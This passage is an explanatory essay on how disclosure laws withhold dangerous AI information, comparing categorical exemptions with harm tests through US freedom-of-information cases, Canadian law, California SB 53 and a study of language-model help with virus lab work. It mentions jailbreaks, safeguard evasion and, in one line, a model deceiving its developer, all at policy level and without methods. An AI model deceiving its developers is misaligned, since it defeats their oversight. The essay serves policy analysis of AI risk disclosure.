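# Categorical and case-by-case exemptions for dangerous AI information

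## What is withheld, from whom, and the two ways of deciding

Governments, companies and researchers publish much about what AI systems can do, how developers test them and what goes wrong with them. Some of that information could help someone cause serious harm, for example by showing how to get past the filters that stop a model from giving advice on weapons. Freedom-of-information statutes, AI transparency laws and researchers' publication norms therefore all allow some secrecy. Each is a disclosure regime, a set of rules or norms about what people must make public or give to an authority, and what they may withhold.

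A regime can protect dangerous material in two ways. A categorical exemption withholds every record in a defined class, without anyone assessing whether releasing a particular record would do harm. A case-by-case exemption withholds a record, or part of one, only after someone has made a judgement about that record.

### One record, two outcomes

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site brought 153 people with almost no lab experience to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. About half the participants had only the internet. The others also had the leading language models of the day, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance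 on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from the models.

An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts weighed the risks of publishing and authorised it. The paper's data and code statements list the trial's plans and analysis code, but not the participants' chat transcripts or laboratory notebooks. Participant privacy, as well as hazard, might explain the omission.

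Suppose a government agency held the whole file and a journalist requested it. Under a categorical exemption for, say, "assessments of AI assistance with biological weapons", the official decides only whether the file belongs to the class. It does, so everything stays secret, including a headline result that many readers would find reassuring. Under a case-by-case exemption, the official has to read the file and ask how each part could be misused. The official would probably release the completion rates and the statistical code but withhold transcripts of unfiltered models coaching novices through virus production. Splitting a file like this depends on segregability, the duty to release the harmless parts of a record when other parts are exempt. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2023) gives officials the example of a paragraph in which only the first sentence contains protected information.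 They black out that sentence and release the rest.

The case-by-case outcome looks clearly better, but the part it would hold back turned out to matter. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right DNA fragments for a cloning task. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made poor lab technique look like the main obstacle. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, went through the transcripts and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reports that many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate could be as high as 41%, roughly double what the original count implied. The models' bad advice caused much of the failure, and 2026 models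 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

A reader who saw only the published rates could therefore have drawn too comforting a conclusion, and it took people with the sensitive records to correct it. This is a loss of accountability, meaning that the public, legislators, courts or researchers can no longer check something because information is withheld. Categorical and case-by-case exemptions both cause such losses. The size of the loss depends on how much they withhold and whether anyone outside the original team can still see the withheld information.

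### Four questions inside an exemption

*Strengthening the Access to Information Act*, a Department of Justice Canada discussion paper on reforming the country's freedom-of-information statute, distinguishes the two methods. A class-based exemption applies whenever information fits the statutory description, regardless of what its release would lead to. An injury-based exemption applies only where the head of the institution can reasonably expect harm. The Act contains both kinds. It exempts investigative techniques as a class, but it exempts information that could help someone commit an offence only on a showing of harm. Guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2024) still uses the same two tests.

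The labels "categorical" and "case-by-case" describe only part of an exemption. People arguing about secrecy often conflate four questions: how the law defines the exempt class, whether anyone must show harm, whether a public interest can override the exemption, and who decides and who reviews the decision.

Lawmakers can define an exempt class of information by its source, by a label someone has already put on it, or by its content. Department of Justice Canada gives a justification for each. Information from another government or a company in some sense belongs to the supplier; another law or privilege may already protect labelled material; and some content, such as plans for an investigation, is presumed harmful to release. For AI, "everything a developer sends the regulator in confidence" is a class by source, and "working instructions for evading a model's safeguards" is a class by content.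 Only the content-based class matches the danger at all closely; a class by source, for example, covers everything the supplier sent, whether or not it is dangerous.

A harm test requires whoever wants secrecy to show that release would probably damage a named interest. Canada's Information Commissioner, the official who oversees the Act, wanted more such tests and thought one would protect sensitive police information well enough. The Department had doubts, and gave the example of a company seeking approval for a new drug, which might be unable to show that disclosure would cost it money because the drug had never been on the market. It also feared that foreign governments would share less if Canada could not promise secrecy outright. The drug example applies fairly well to AI, since a developer reporting a near miss with an unreleased model has no past damage to point to. But the test requires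 only a reasonable expectation of harm, not proof, and the Department itself noted that some other jurisdictions use such a test to protect policing information.

An exemption can have a public-interest override whether or not it has a harm test. The override requires exempt information to be released when the public interest in it outweighs the harm. A table attached to the Department of Justice Canada paper lists 15 class-based and 11 injury-based exemptions, and two of each type have an override. British law allows similar combinations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information there, explains in *The prejudice test* that officials must weigh the public interest before using any "qualified" exemption, and that some qualified exemptions are class-based. An override can also require disclosure that is likely to cause harm. In a case about two BBC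 contracts for collecting the licence fee, the ICO agreed that disclosure would probably hurt the broadcaster commercially but found the harm too slight to outweigh the public interest.

Some Canadian exemptions are mandatory, while others let the head of the institution release material that fits the exemption. Nine of these discretionary exemptions are class-based, so the head can still judge individual cases even where the law requires no proof of harm. The Act states as a principle that someone independent of government should review these decisions. Under a harm test, the reviewer can ask whether the predicted damage is believable, but under a purely categorical exemption she can ask only whether the record belongs to the class, and if the class is broad, the answer is nearly always yes.

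### Kinds of hazardous AI information

Hazardous AI information concerns a system's capabilities, safeguards, flaws or incidents, and its release could help someone cause serious harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, ISED, advises people who test models on what to hold back. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, describes how outsiders could use more disclosure. Together with the trial above, these two papers suggest a rough way to sort hazardous information.

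| Kind | What release could do | What outsiders would use it to check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results: how well a model performs a dangerous task | Point an attacker to the most helpful model, or to the step where it helps most | Whether the developer had good grounds for releasing the model |
| Test methods: question sets, scoring rules, attack prompts | Hand over correct answers about weapons or cyberattacks | Whether the test measures what the evaluator claims |
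| Safeguard details: filters, monitoring, protection of the model's files | Show an attacker what to get around | Whether the protections exist and address the stated risks |
| Unfixed flaws: for example a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards | Allow attacks before a repair, sometimes on other companies' models too | Whether the developer repaired the flaw, and how quickly |
| Incident reports | Describe a method of misuse that still works | Whether safeguards held up in use, and whether regulators reacted |
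| Safety plans: risk thresholds and planned responses | Expose gaps in security or monitoring | Whether the company does what it promised |

Within every row, the danger depends heavily on the level of detail. Bommasani and colleagues thought developers could publish general facts about risks without weakening security, especially where other systems had already shown the same risks. They thought specific vulnerabilities needed more care, including advance notice to whoever could fix them. ISED makes a similar distinction for test sets. An evaluator who cannot safely release questions about weapons can still explain how she built and validated them, describe the data, and perhaps include invented examples. This is a problem for categorical exemptions because the easiest classes to define are types of document. "Incident reports" is a clear class, but it covers both instructions for an attack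 and the bare fact that an attack took place.

Hazard is only one reason to withhold such material. ISED advises evaluators to keep many test questions private, even harmless ones, because a test is no longer valid if developers train later models on its questions. Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks, and concern for public safety probably does not explain all of the missing 69%.

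### Four routes, and different audiences

The same fact can become public by several routes, and who decides whether to release it depends on the route. When someone requests a record from a government agency, officials decide first, and a commissioner or court may review their decision. When a law requires companies to publish documents, the company normally makes the first decision about what to withhold. When a company reports to a regulator in confidence, the legislature may have decided in advance whether the information can be released. When publication is voluntary, the authors decide, perhaps with a board they chose themselves, as in the Active Site trial. Two of that board's members represented organisations that had funded the work.

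A single statute can treat these routes differently. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. They may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This is a case-by-case exemption in which the company makes the first decision. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and California exempts those reports as a class from its public-records law. Withholding a paragraph about a security weakness could therefore require a justification if it appears in the published plan but not if it appears in an incident report.

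Voluntary publication fills some of the gaps. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for risky biological research. The physician Gounder (2026) described the report in *Anthropic report* the day it came out. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual injury or damage, or a model that deceives its own developer, so it probably wouldn't cover a worrying conversation that the company blocked in time. The company then largely decides what the public learns about such cases.

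Information withheld from the public can still be shared with others. ISED distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need the full details of a flaw to repair it. Giving these audiences different amounts of detail is called tiered disclosure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a four-level version that includes sharing with vetted researchers who try to reproduce a result. Tiers would have suited the Active Site file, with the completion rates going to everyone and the transcripts to people like the SecureBio and RAND team. Someone still has to decide what goes into each tier, either by category or record by record.

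### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gave a general economic account of this choice, distinguishing rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a numerical speed limit, before anyone acts, whereas a judge decides the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, when applying it to what a driver did. Rules typically take more work to create because lawmakers must settle the answer in advance. Standards tend to take more work to use, because each person must predict how the standard will apply and each adjudicator must then decide.

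A categorical exemption is a rule in this sense, and a harm test is a standard. A category is drafted once, while harm must be judged anew for every record, so categories look better when an office handles many similar records and harm tests look better when records are few and varied. The Active Site paper had a ten-member advisory board, which gives some idea of what careful judgement can take. An agency with hundreds of incident reports could hardly convene ten specialists for each.

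The hard part of writing a good category is finding out beforehand which records are dangerous. A legislature can skip that work and still write a rule, since Kaplow treated a law's level of detail as separate from its timing, and a category set in advance can be crude or detailed. California exempted its incident reports, along with two other kinds of report, in one sentence. A crude category takes little effort to draft but leads to overbroad secrecy, the withholding of information whose release would do little or no harm. A narrower category, such as working jailbreaks against models still in service, would catch fewer harmless records but take more effort to draft. Any full comparison of categorical and case-by-case exemptions has to count the harm from such mistakes as well as the effort of drafting and judging.

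Predictability favours rules. Kaplow observed that when people can easily tell how a rule applies to them, their conduct is more likely to follow it. A company deciding how frank to be in a report can know from a categorical exemption that the report will stay out of the public files, but under a harm test it has to guess what an official will decide. Department of Justice Canada defended mandatory exemptions on similar grounds, as a firm assurance to those who supply sensitive information. How much this assurance increases frankness is an empirical question. The effect is presumably smaller where the law compels the report, though a company can still choose how much to put in it.

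However, the facts behind an AI category go out of date quickly. The Active Site transcripts contain a lot of wrong advice from 2025 models, and a similar set from 2026 would probably contain more advice that works. An official applying a harm test can take that into account on the next request, whereas a category stays the same until someone amends it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but that review does not include the list of reports exempt from public-records requests.

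## Withholding by category in United States freedom-of-information law

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, gives anyone the right to request records from US federal executive agencies. It doesn't apply to companies, so it covers an AI developer's documents only once an agency holds them. The agency must release a requested record unless one of nine exemptions covers it. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) explains that the exemptions permit withholding but do not themselves require it. A requester who disagrees with the agency's decision can appeal within the agency and then sue. A federal judge decides the question afresh, and the agency must justify what it withheld.

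Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). They closed about half of processed requests for procedural reasons, such as having no matching records. Of the 824,767 they reviewed for exemptions, they granted 18.9% in full and 74.8% in part, and refused 6.3% outright.

The exemptions differ a lot in what an agency has to prove. The table covers those most relevant to dangerous information and gives each one's share of all exemptions agencies cited in 2025.

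| Exemption | What it covers | Must the agency show harm? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified defence and foreign-policy information | Yes, when an official classifies it | 0.21% |
| 2 | Internal personnel rules and practices | No | 0.11% |
| 3 | Anything another federal statute exempts | Only if that statute has a harm test | 7.11% |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Not to meet the definition, since 2019 | 0.68% |
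| 7(A) | Law-enforcement records whose release could interfere with proceedings | Yes, but often by type of record | 0.71% |
| 7(C) | Law-enforcement records whose release could invade privacy | Yes, but sometimes by type of record | 25.07% |
| 7(E) | Law-enforcement techniques and guidelines | For guidelines, a risk that people will evade the law | 23.45% |
| 7(F) | Law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone | Yes | 0.20% |

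### Secrecy rules borrowed from other statutes

Exemption 3 covers records that other federal statutes keep secret. A statute qualifies if it leaves officials no discretion about withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of material to be withheld. If Congress passed it after 28 October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 expressly. A judge then decides whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls within it.

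A newspaper in South Dakota, the *Argus Leader*, won on the second question. It had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food-stamp payments. The department relied on a statute protecting information that shops submit in order to join the programme. In 2014 a federal appeals court agreed that the statute qualified, but held that the payment figures fell outside it, because they did not come from anything the shops had submitted. Nobody had to decide whether publishing the figures would hurt a shop. (That question came up later, under a different exemption.)

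The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Freedom of Information Act* (2021) that 91 agencies cited 256 of the borrowed statutes more than 525,000 times between fiscal years 2010 and 2019. Courts had confirmed that 81 of the 256 qualified as grounds for withholding records. The other 175 may still be valid, since perhaps nobody had challenged them, and the Department of Justice reviews newly reported statutes. But an agency can withhold records under a statute for years before any judge considers whether it qualifies.

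Annual use of Exemption 3 rose by 135% between 2012 and 2019, from about 31,000 to 72,000, while the number of requests processed rose by only 32%. The fiscal 2025 entries in the Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3* add up to roughly 118,000 uses. But requests grew faster than use of the exemption between 2019 and 2025, so its share of all exemptions cited fell from 7.4% to 7.1%.

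Most of the 2025 uses have little to do with dangerous technology. Visa records account for 56,184 of them and transport security for another 20,910. By contrast, agencies cited the statutes on nuclear weapons data 61 times, two statutes on dangerous biological agents 10 times, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act's protection for threat reports 8 times. The low counts might mean that few people ask for such records, or that agencies use other exemptions.

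Some of the statutes that Exemption 3 incorporates contain their own harm tests. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes one that protects the location of a significant cave if disclosure would create a substantial risk of harm, theft or destruction. Another protects information from investigations of building failures if the director finds that releasing it might jeopardise public safety. Whether Exemption 3 works categorically therefore depends on the underlying statute. Agencies must generally foresee harm before withholding information, but the Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that this rule doesn't apply where the statute flatly prohibits release.

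Cramer (2026), in *An End to Topictivity*, objects that these statutes make documents secret because of their topic, however useful they would be to citizens and journalists. The objection is strongest for statutes that have no harm test or public-interest override. It also applies to categories that depend on the supplier's wishes. One statute on the 2025 list protects information that the government obtains under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, if the President deems it confidential or the supplier requests confidential treatment. Agencies used this exemption only four times that year, but President Biden had relied on the same Act in 2023 to make AI developers report safety-test results. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Under a rule like this, a company's request can be enough to exempt a report from disclosure.

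### Intelligence sources and the mosaic argument

The scope of a borrowed category also depends on how judges read it. *CIA v. Sims* (1985) concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme that funded research on controlling human behaviour, including experiments on people who did not know they were subjects. A lawyer, John Sims, and a doctor, Sidney Wolfe, asked which institutions and researchers had taken part. The CIA named the institutions that agreed to be identified and withheld the other names under a 1947 statute that made its director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods".

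The Supreme Court held that an intelligence source is anyone who provides, or whom the CIA engages to provide, information that the agency needs for its intelligence work. It rejected an appeals court's narrower definition, which counted someone as a source only if the CIA could not reasonably have expected to get the information without promising secrecy. Even a published journal can qualify, and the Court gave the example of an obscure Eastern European technical journal. Anyone could read it, but an adversary might find it valuable to know that the CIA subscribed.

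The Court also let the CIA withhold names of institutions, because an observer might use them to work out who the researchers were. Here it relied on what lawyers call the mosaic argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. An adversary already holds some pieces of information, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows which.
2. The value of a new piece depends on the pieces the adversary already has.
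3. A piece that looks harmless by itself may therefore complete a harmful picture.
4. The agency sees more of the picture than a judge does, so the judge should defer to it.

The first three steps are plausible, and people do combine scattered facts in this way. But they are true of nearly any record, so they cannot show which ones are dangerous. The fourth step takes the decision away from the only outsider who could demand a reason. Justice Marshall, who agreed with the result in *Sims* but not the reasoning, objected that the Court had let the agency presume secrecy for a huge range of its files, and that no requester could rebut this presumption. He would have sent such claims through the classification system, where a court can at least ask whether an official classified the record properly.

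David Pozen made the fullest critique in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that the theory is basically valid, but objected that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 agencies used it more aggressively and in unfalsifiable forms, while courts became very deferential. If an agency says only that a fact might fit with something else, no evidence could prove it wrong. Pozen wanted judges to scrutinise these claims more closely. That seems right, and a judge could start by asking the agency to explain plausibly which other facts an adversary would need and what combining them would reveal.

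Mosaic reasoning can also weaken a harm test. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington let the government withhold the names of people it had detained after the September 11 attacks. The court applied Exemption 7(A), which requires a prediction of harm, but it largely deferred to the government's prediction. According to the Department of Justice's later guide to the exemption, the court found it reasonable to expect that terrorist groups could use the names to map the investigation.

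The argument will probably come up often for AI. A table of a model's filters, a description of its monitoring and a list of failed attacks could each be fairly harmless alone but together show an attacker where to try next. But the same reasoning would apply to almost every published safety evaluation.

### Categories that grew out of harm judgements

In *NLRB v. Robbins Tire & Rubber Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court let an agency predict harm for a whole type of record. Robbins Tire faced a hearing before the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, over alleged unfair treatment of workers. The company requested the Board's witness statements in advance. To withhold them under Exemption 7(A), the Board had to show that release would interfere with its proceedings, and the company argued that the Board had to show this for each statement. The Court ruled that the Board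 could show it once for all such statements, because employers in case after case could use their power over workers to intimidate witnesses.

This category has two limits that the one in *Sims* lacks. It applies only when a proceeding is pending or expected, and the Board's own rules gave the other side a witness's statement once the witness had testified. Withholding by type saves an agency much of the work of arguing about each document, but the agency must still read them all. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) describes a later appeals decision, *Bevis v. Department of State*, which requires the agency to define types of documents by their function, review every document to assign it to a type, and explain to the court how releasing each type would interfere with the proceeding.

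*Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989) extended the approach to privacy. A journalist and a press-freedom group wanted the FBI's criminal-history file on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Exemption 7(C) calls for weighing privacy against the public interest in release. The Court held that judges need not do this separately for each criminal-history file, because the balance typically favours privacy when a third party asks for law-enforcement records about a private citizen and the records would reveal nothing about the government's conduct.

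A rap sheet mostly compiles arrests and convictions that were public when they happened. The Court still thought the compiled file much more intrusive than the same facts scattered across courthouses, where few people would ever gather them. This reasoning partly resembles the mosaic argument, but here the compilation already existed and the judges could say exactly what it added.

Categories like these save effort when the answer would nearly always be the same, but an unusual case gets that answer too, even when a different one might be better. Medico's file might have shown something about how a defence contractor got its business, and the Court accepted that there could be some public interest in it. It still ruled that the file was exempt from disclosure, because a rap sheet would not directly reveal anything about the congressman's conduct or the Defense Department's.

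### The Navy's explosives maps

The clearest example of a category for dangerous information was an extension of Exemption 2 that lasted thirty years before the Supreme Court abolished it. Exemption 2 covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Many lawyers long took that to mean parking rules and sick leave. In 1981, however, the appeals court in Washington used the exemption to protect a manual that trained federal agents in surveillance. The court ruled in *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* that Exemption 2 also covered predominantly internal material whose release would significantly risk helping people to evade the law. Lawyers called this extension "High 2" and the original, routine part "Low 2".

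Glen Milner lived near Puget Sound in Washington State, where the Navy stores weapons and explosives on Indian Island. In 2003 and 2004 he requested the data the Navy uses to decide how far apart to store munitions so that one explosion won't set off another. The Navy often uses this data to make maps of hypothetical blasts. Neighbours could use the maps to learn how much danger they lived with, but a terrorist could also use them to choose which building to attack. The Navy refused the request, citing High 2, and two lower courts agreed.

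The Supreme Court reversed them by eight votes to one in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Justice Kagan's opinion reasoned that a "personnel" file is a file about employees, not any file that an employee uses. Blast maps have nothing to do with hiring, pay or discipline, so High 2 had no basis in the statute. The Court accepted the Navy's statement that releasing the maps would significantly risk undermining the safe storage of weapons, but ruled against the Navy because Congress had written no exemption for such information.

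High 2 contained a kind of harm test, the risk of evasion, but judges disagreed about how serious the risk had to be and whether to weigh the public interest against it. Kagan pointed out that they had little to guide them because the statute had no words for them to interpret. Agencies also stretched the category. The Forest Service had repeatedly used Exemption 2 to withhold the locations of birds' nests. Use of the exemption rose by 344% between 1998 and 2006, compared with 83% for exemptions overall, and agencies cited it more than 72,000 times in 2009. Those totals include Low 2 and many refusals that were probably justified, so they are only weak evidence of abuse. The Forest Service's refusals are better evidence, although courts eventually ordered it to release the nest locations.

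Justice Breyer, the lone dissenter, thought High 2 had worked. He listed material that courts had let agencies withhold under it, including blueprints of buildings that stored biological agents, documents that would help hackers get into NASA's computers, assessments of weaknesses in the Commerce Department's computer security, and prison guidelines for controlling riots. Several of these resemble hazardous AI information. He wanted judges to interpret the Act in a way that would work in practice for very different agencies. The majority replied that Congress had already weighed disclosure against secrecy, and that judges should not assess case by case whether disclosure interferes with good government.

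Kagan suggested other ways the government could protect the maps. It could classify them, even after receiving a request for them, ask Congress for a new statute that would exempt them through Exemption 3, or argue under Exemption 7(F) that they were law-enforcement records whose release would endanger lives. Justice Alito wrote separately to encourage the last argument, since he thought law enforcement included preventing crime and keeping places secure. Breyer doubted that these alternatives would be enough, because building plans and computer passwords are often not law-enforcement records, and classifying a map makes it harder to share with the local fire department.

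The Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* told agencies that the decision had overturned thirty years of precedent, and discussed alternatives. Agencies have since almost stopped citing Exemption 2. Its share in fiscal 2025 was 0.11%, or fewer than 2,000 citations.

Congress replaced the lost protection for one department, the Department of Defense, at the end of 2011. Section 130e of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense exempt "critical infrastructure security information". This means unclassified information revealing weaknesses that an attacker could exploit to do significant damage to the military's operations or property, and it specifically includes information on explosives safety. The Secretary must decide in writing that the information fits the definition and that the public interest in releasing it does not outweigh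 the case for withholding it. Anyone can ask for the decision and the reasons.

Section 130e is a better design than High 2 in several respects. Congress wrote the category, likely damage is part of the definition, and an official has to consider the public interest and record having done so. It also addresses Breyer's concern about the fire brigade, because the department can share the information with state and local governments while keeping control of it, and state disclosure laws cannot force its release. However, the department that wants secrecy also weighs it against the public interest, and can withhold the information when the two are equal. Agencies cited section 130e 304 times in fiscal 2025.

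Milner never got the maps. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of "High 2" exemption*, the military labelled them critical infrastructure security information, and he closed his case after the Navy released a few other documents and agreed to pay more than $75,000 towards his lawyers' fees.

### Confidential business information after *Argus Leader*

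Exemption 4 is probably the most important exemption for AI companies that send documents to a federal agency. It protects trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that the government obtains from someone outside it and that is "privileged or confidential". From 1974, most courts treated information that the government had required a company to supply as confidential if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm, or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., adopted an easier test for information that companies gave voluntarily, treating it as confidential if the company customarily kept it from the public.

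The Supreme Court ended the competitive-harm test in a case that began with the *Argus Leader*'s food-stamp request. After the department lost under Exemption 3, it tried Exemption 4. A trial judge heard evidence from the grocery industry and found that publishing each shop's payments might have some effect on competition but would probably not cause substantial harm, so she ordered release. The department gave up, and a grocers' trade association took over the appeal. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court ruled 6–3 for the grocers. Justice Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" ordinarily means private or secret, and that the text Congress enacted does not require competitive harm.

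Information now qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would have kept a weaker harm test, requiring that release cause genuine harm to the owner's business. He feared that otherwise a company that preferred secrecy and an agency willing to promise it could keep information from the public for no good reason.

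Suppose an AI developer gives an agency unpublished results from tests of whether its model helps with cyberattacks, and the agency promises to keep them confidential. If the results count as commercial, they meet the exemption's definition whether they are dangerous or only embarrassing, and nobody has to decide if they would help an attacker or a competitor. How a company treats information is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A test based on secrecy would cover a dull account of safety-team staffing that the company kept private, but not working attack instructions that it had carelessly published.

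The exemption covers only information obtained from outside the government, so an agency's own conclusions about a model don't automatically qualify, although passages that repeat the company's data may. A developer also cannot easily claim that it customarily keeps information private if it publishes the same information elsewhere. California's law requiring developers to publish their safety plans could therefore narrow what those companies can keep secret under the federal exemption.

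### Classified information and secrecy from birth

Exemption 1 covers information that an official has classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, if it is "in fact properly classified". The President sets the criteria for classification. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, the government must own or control the information, and the information must fall within a listed subject, such as weapons systems or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. An authorised official must also determine that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage.

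The order also accepts a stricter form of the mosaic argument, under which an official may classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if together they reveal an additional connection that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the separate facts don't reveal. An agency may classify a record after someone has requested it only document by document, with a senior official taking part or directing the work. Classification does at least require someone to predict damage, though courts tend to defer to these predictions, and Breyer, dissenting in *Milner*, cited Congress's finding that officials classify too much.

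Nuclear weapons data, by contrast, is secret without any official having to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, following a similar law of 1946, defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or on using that material to produce energy. People call this data "born secret" because its secrecy begins as soon as it exists. It stays secret until the government decides that publication would pose no undue risk. Agencies withhold it under Exemption 3. On its face, the definition does not depend on who produced the data, so it seems to cover the work of a physicist at home using public textbooks. A similar law for AI could cover a jailbreak that an outside researcher discovered on her own laptop.

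In 1979 the government tried to enforce the rule against *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, that planned to print an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a freelance writer with no access to classified documents, had worked out the bomb's main principles from published material, interviews and tours of government plants. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy kept citizens out of a debate they were entitled to join. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained restricted data and that even public facts could become dangerous once someone had selected and assembled them.

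Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. Because the case involved a prior restraint on the press, which the US Constitution almost never permits, he considered the likely effects of publication as well as the category of the information. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to a bomb, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. The government can withhold its own file on this subject simply because the file belongs to the category, but the judge required a finding of grave and irreparable harm before silencing a private writer, even temporarily.

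The secrets were already becoming public while the case was in court. A researcher for the defence found detailed reports on thermonuclear weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In September another Madison paper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the information in Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court ever decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret as soon as that person has them.

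## Testing each record for harm in United States freedom-of-information law

Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency may withhold information only if it can reasonably foresee that releasing it would damage an interest that one of the exemptions protects, or if the law forbids release. For most exemptions, showing that a record belongs to an exempt class is therefore no longer enough. The agency must also consider releasing part of a record whenever it can't release the whole. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's guide to the amendment, *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, traces the harm test to a 2009 memorandum by Attorney General Eric Holder.

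### A bank monitor's report, step by step

A long dispute over a report on the bank HSBC shows how the method works. In 2012, federal prosecutors charged HSBC with breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws, then deferred the prosecution on condition that the bank accept an independent monitor. The monitor's first annual report, in 2015, ran to about a thousand pages. Like a safety evaluation of an AI developer, it could be useful for both oversight and misuse. The public could use it to check whether the bank was repairing its controls, and criminals could use it to find weaknesses in them. In July 2019, Jason Leopold, a BuzzFeed journalist, asked the Department of Justice for at least part of the report.

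The department first had to name an exemption. It cited Exemption 8, which covers reports prepared for the regulators of financial institutions, and the trial judge, Rudolph Contreras, agreed that the exemption applied to the entire report. At this stage, it did not matter whether a particular page would help a money launderer.

The Justice Department then had to show harm. In *Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, Inc. v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), Judge Rogers wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the agency must address harm separately from whether the exemption applies. The department had asserted harm only briefly, as part of its argument that Exemption 8 applied.

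An agency must segregate and release any part of the record that falls outside the exemption. Rogers held that it must then do the same within the exempt parts, releasing whatever would do no foreseeable harm. A government lawyer and a lawyer for the bank had sworn that the whole report was exempt, but that addressed only the first duty.

Agencies usually justify withholding records by filing sworn declarations and a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 lawsuit, which describes each withheld record and the ground for withholding it. The requester has never seen the records, so she has little besides these filings on which to base her arguments. A judge who doubts the filings can read the records privately.

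In the HSBC dispute, a different judge had already examined the report for potential harm. John Gleeson, who supervised the bank's agreement with prosecutors, read the report after someone asked him to unseal it. He considered whether release would discourage bank employees and foreign regulators from cooperating, and whether criminals could exploit what they learned. In 2016 he ordered the report released with redactions covering country names, processes that criminals could exploit, confidential material from foreign regulators, and anything that identified employees. A higher court reversed his order because it didn't consider the report a court document, and it didn't address the redactions. Leopold therefore sought only the version that Gleeson had approved.

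The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 2024 because the Justice Department had never explained why releasing a redacted report would do harm. The department had argued that a redacted report would lack context, but Judge Rogers replied that Exemption 8 does not protect context. She also noted that the trial judge could still reach the same result on better evidence. In March 2025 he denied both sides' motions for judgment, but in a later opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Leopold v. DOJ*, he again ruled for the department, which was still withholding the entire report. The case then returned to the appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ D.C. Circuit* defended his finding that even partial disclosure would foreseeably cause harm.

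Two judges considered the same thousand pages and disagreed about whether the public could safely see any of them. Gleeson was applying a constitutional right of access to court documents rather than FOIA, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result of a harm test depends heavily on the judgment of the person applying it.

### Why boilerplate failed

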